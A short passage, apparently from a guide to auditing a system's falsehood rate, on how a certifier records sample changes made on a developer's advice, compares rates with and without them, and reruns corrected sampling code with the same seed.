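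The developer's advice can influence the sample, so the certifier should record each change it makes on that advice and calculate the falsehood rate with and without the change. Removing automated tests hardly matters if the rate falls from 3.4% to 3.3%, but if it falls to 2.0%, the certifier should read some of the removed entries before accepting the developer's explanation. If someone finds a fault in the sampling code after the draw, the certifier should correct the code, rerun it with the same seed and publish both results.
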